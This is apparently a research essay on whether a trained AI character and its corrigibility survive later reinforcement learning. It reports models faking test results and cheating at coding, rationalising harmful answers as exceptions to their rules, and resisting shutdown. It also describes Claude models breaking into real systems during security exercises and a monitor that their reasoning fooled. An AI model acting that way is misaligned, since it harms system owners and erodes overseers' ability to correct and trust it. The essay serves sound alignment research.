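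Carlsmith found it plausible that AIs will have some strange motives. But he objected that the argument assumes an AI that becomes an "arbitrarily powerful dictator of the universe", a position in which he wouldn't trust a human either. In that scenario, even an AI with perfect values takes over. He would prefer that developers build AIs that follow instructions safely and help people prepare for more capable systems. These AIs wouldn't need perfect values.

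He also compared AIs to image classifiers, which generalise differently from people on some inputs and can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus. Similarly, an AI with strange motives will do strange things in some situations, but it doesn't follow that it will do them in the situations that matter most, or that it will try to seize power. This is a good reply to an argument based only on strangeness. It's less reassuring about a system that searches for unusual plans, because such a system creates unusual situations for itself.

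### Errors that people can correct

Carlsmith's alternative depends on people being able to fix an AI's mistakes. The LessWrong post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes Paul Christiano's argument that this could work. An agent usually prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so any error in those preferences persists. But a corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly, so errors can shrink over time.

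Ten rounds of self-correction leave about 3 per cent of the error if each round removes 30 per cent of it, but make the error 2.6 times as large if each round adds 10 per cent. The first selection therefore only has to be good enough for errors to shrink. With 20 weights, developers could start with steps of 1/4, which take 40 bits. They would still need another 160 bits to reach steps of 1/1,024, but could supply them later, when they know more about what they want.

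Developers can get many of the weights roughly right and adjust them later, but they need to get the willingness to accept correction right at the start. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes Christiano's idea as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, work out what went wrong and fix it. An agent that isn't corrigible generally has a reason to interfere with that process.

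It is unclear how exact that trait has to be. Carlsmith said nobody has made an argument for the "fragility of corrigibility" comparable to the one for the fragility of value. MIRI's shutdown-button puzzle comes close, but it concerns ideal maximisers. Carlsmith accepted that an AI with a long-term aim has reasons to resist being stopped. He doubted that developers could solve this by keeping the AI uncertain about what people want, because it might resolve the uncertainty and then stop deferring to them.

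Current models are less reliably corrigible than one would like. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested recent models from OpenAI and other laboratories on seven beneficial traits. Scores rose with each generation of OpenAI's models, but corrigibility was still a relative weakness.

Accepting correction is also in tension with keeping a good goal. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers the complaint that an AI is easy to turn evil if it doesn't resist attempts to do so. Developers want the goal to change only when they deliberately correct it. But they correct it with the same methods they use to teach coding, and an accidental reward changes the weights in the same way as an intended one.

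### What later rewards do to the selected goal

After post-training has selected a character, reinforcement learning on tasks continues to supply information, mostly about whether the tasks succeeded. For example, a coding assistant may have learned to admit when it can't finish a job. Training reinforces this trait if graders reward honest reports of failure. But if they reward faked results, the assistant may learn to be honest in conversations but not with test suites, or stop being honest altogether.

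Most tasks may not test honesty, in which case the trait can survive because nothing contradicts it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the opinions that Llama and Qwen models expressed on subjects such as immigration. Training on example answers changed these opinions early. In one case, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, getting close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Later training on standard preference comparisons usually changed opinions much less, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. Opinions changed more when the researchers used comparisons between answers with different values.

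Even harmless training can weaken a trait that a model has already learned. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that mixing general-purpose answers into the training from the start preserved a trait, while training on the same answers afterwards weakened it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a more extreme case in very small networks that had learned rules of conduct from people. Further training that rewarded only finishing the task raised some networks' probability of breaking the rules from less than 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Replaying the earlier lessons during this training prevented the change.

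Large models have done better when later rewards didn't oppose the trait. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their documents and stories lasted through reinforcement learning, and that alignment kept improving. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The resulting model beat one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other tests. The improvement depended on which behaviour was rewarded, since the same conversations produced no significant improvement on the tests they checked when only general helpfulness was rewarded.

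They then trained the improved model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The researchers point out that they can't tell from this comparison whether rewarding good traits made the model more resistant or whether any large amount of reinforcement learning would have done so.

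In OpenAI's experiment with documents about good and bad AIs, all the copies became better aligned on most conversation tests as their reasoning training continued. This training had a larger effect than which documents they had read, which suggests that a character set early may not last. *Alignment Pretraining* cites contrary evidence that models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies from pretraining. If both findings are right, traits that developers add between pretraining and reinforcement learning may be the most likely to be lost.

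### When rewards oppose the character

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded a model for acting against its character. They first trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, which included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems.

After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for the original model given the same rewards. After 120 steps, there was little difference between them. The character-trained models gave 92 per cent of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules didn't cover the request, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". For the original model, the figure was 34 per cent.

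This is a clear case of narrowing, because the models still had the rule but made exceptions wherever these were rewarded. Other parts of the character survived a separate round of training that rewarded cheating at coding. The character-trained models learned to cheat at coding, but on simple writing tasks with exploitable grading they still cheated about half as often as the original model. The experiment was artificial, since half of the requests in each batch had the mathematical disguise, and real training wouldn't oppose a rule so consistently.

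In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a large open model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a charter of egalitarian rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

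Replacing 164 of the examples with ones in which profit won reduced this to 13 per cent. Each example was a choice among five ships, which takes at most 2.3 bits to specify, so about 380 bits of choices outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. This is reasonable because only those choices distinguished between the two motives. But it also means a flaw in 2 per cent of the training tasks could undo a carefully chosen motive. The developers might not notice, because the model kept endorsing the charter in conversation about as often as before.

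Reinforcement learning also weakened the charter's influence when no training example opposed the charter. In one model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after training on example answers, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without reasoning. When allowed to reason, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway.

Willingness to accept correction may be especially vulnerable to this. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that almost every training run also rewards models for persisting, acquiring resources and not being shut down. A model that stops halfway through a task to let someone intervene usually gets no reward, unless developers include cases where stopping is the right answer.

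### Whether the character is all there is

A character could survive later training without controlling what the system does. *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour in an AI assistant, and describes two opposing views.

In one picture of how the network relates to the Assistant, the network is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, and the Assistant is its mask. The monster has aims of its own, plays the Assistant because that serves them, and might one day take off the mask. In the other picture, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and the Assistant is a person inside it. The network has no aims, but it determines what the Assistant does, much as the laws of physics determine what people do.

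There are possibilities in between. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters did.

If the operating-system picture is right, reinforcement learning changes the system's goals by changing the Assistant's character, and researchers can look for that change with tools such as persona vectors. But if the shoggoth picture is right, researchers could find the Assistant's character intact and still learn little about what the system would do with more power.

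Some evidence counts against a strong form of the shoggoth picture. When researchers left out the usual chat formatting and gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might. An agent with its own aims would presumably pursue them outside conversations too.

But the Assistant's preferences sometimes affect text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a very harmful one. It wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of this test, its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations are conclusive.

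Some researchers suggest that, as post-training grows, goals that don't belong to any persona could arise from tasks unlike anything a human character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. But each new generation of models is pretrained on more text about earlier AI assistants, which gives it a more detailed character to reuse.

### Reckless models in security tests

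In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing the exercise and biased in how they interpreted evidence that the systems were real. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide what the models had done. The assessment doesn't cover a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported.

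These failures look more like good values applied too narrowly than harmful hidden aims being revealed. But they are weak evidence for either explanation, because a system with hidden aims might also have concentrated on the exercise. They also don't show that reinforcement learning weakened an earlier concern for other people's systems, since that concern may never have extended to situations like these.

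Anthropic examined the training of Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried it most, and found no single cause for that behaviour. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4 per cent of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0 per cent late, so the rewards didn't simply make such reasoning more common. Anthropic suspects that models may have become too ready to assume they are in a simulation, because many training environments are simulations. That assumption was usually correct in training, so the rewards did little to discourage it.

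Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on a few tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. It released a version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. Researchers later started from a copy saved midway through reinforcement learning, which scored 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale where 1 is best. Adding a wider range of such tasks lowered the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Later reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a trait if some of the rewards concern it.

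In the assessment, researchers replayed parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 with and without extra information. The model acted against the real company's system in about 69 per cent of the replays without extra information and 67 per cent of those with more evidence that the company was real. A notice on the system saying that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero.

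The model accepted a clear correction, as the self-correction reply requires, but during the incident nobody knew there was anything to correct. Automated monitoring might not have helped with Mythos 5. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on that incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was hidden.

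### Following a trait through later training

Researchers could test whether a trait lasts by giving copies of one base model different traits, chosen at random, and then training the copies on tasks with reinforcement learning. One trait should be willingness to accept correction. They would save each copy after 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million attempts, and measure how far and how fast its trait had changed, as Bhatia and colleagues did with opinions.

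Some copies would train only on tasks unrelated to the trait. For others, 5 per cent of the tasks would reward keeping the trait, or 0.1, 1 or 2 per cent would reward breaking it. The tests should include long tasks in which keeping the trait makes success harder, because a model can lose a trait in its actions and still endorse it in conversation.

If the trait lasted through a million unrelated attempts and faded only when rewards opposed it, developers would mainly need to remove faulty rewards. If it faded even without opposing rewards, they would have to keep teaching the trait throughout training. If persona vectors predicted the model's behaviour well after 1,000 attempts but poorly after a million, that would suggest something other than the character had begun to steer the model.

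A similar experiment could test how exact the selection must be. One team would plant a known error in a model's goal, and a second team would try to find and correct it over several rounds without being told about it. Repeating this with models that were more or less willing to accept correction would show how willing the first selection has to make a model before errors start to shrink.
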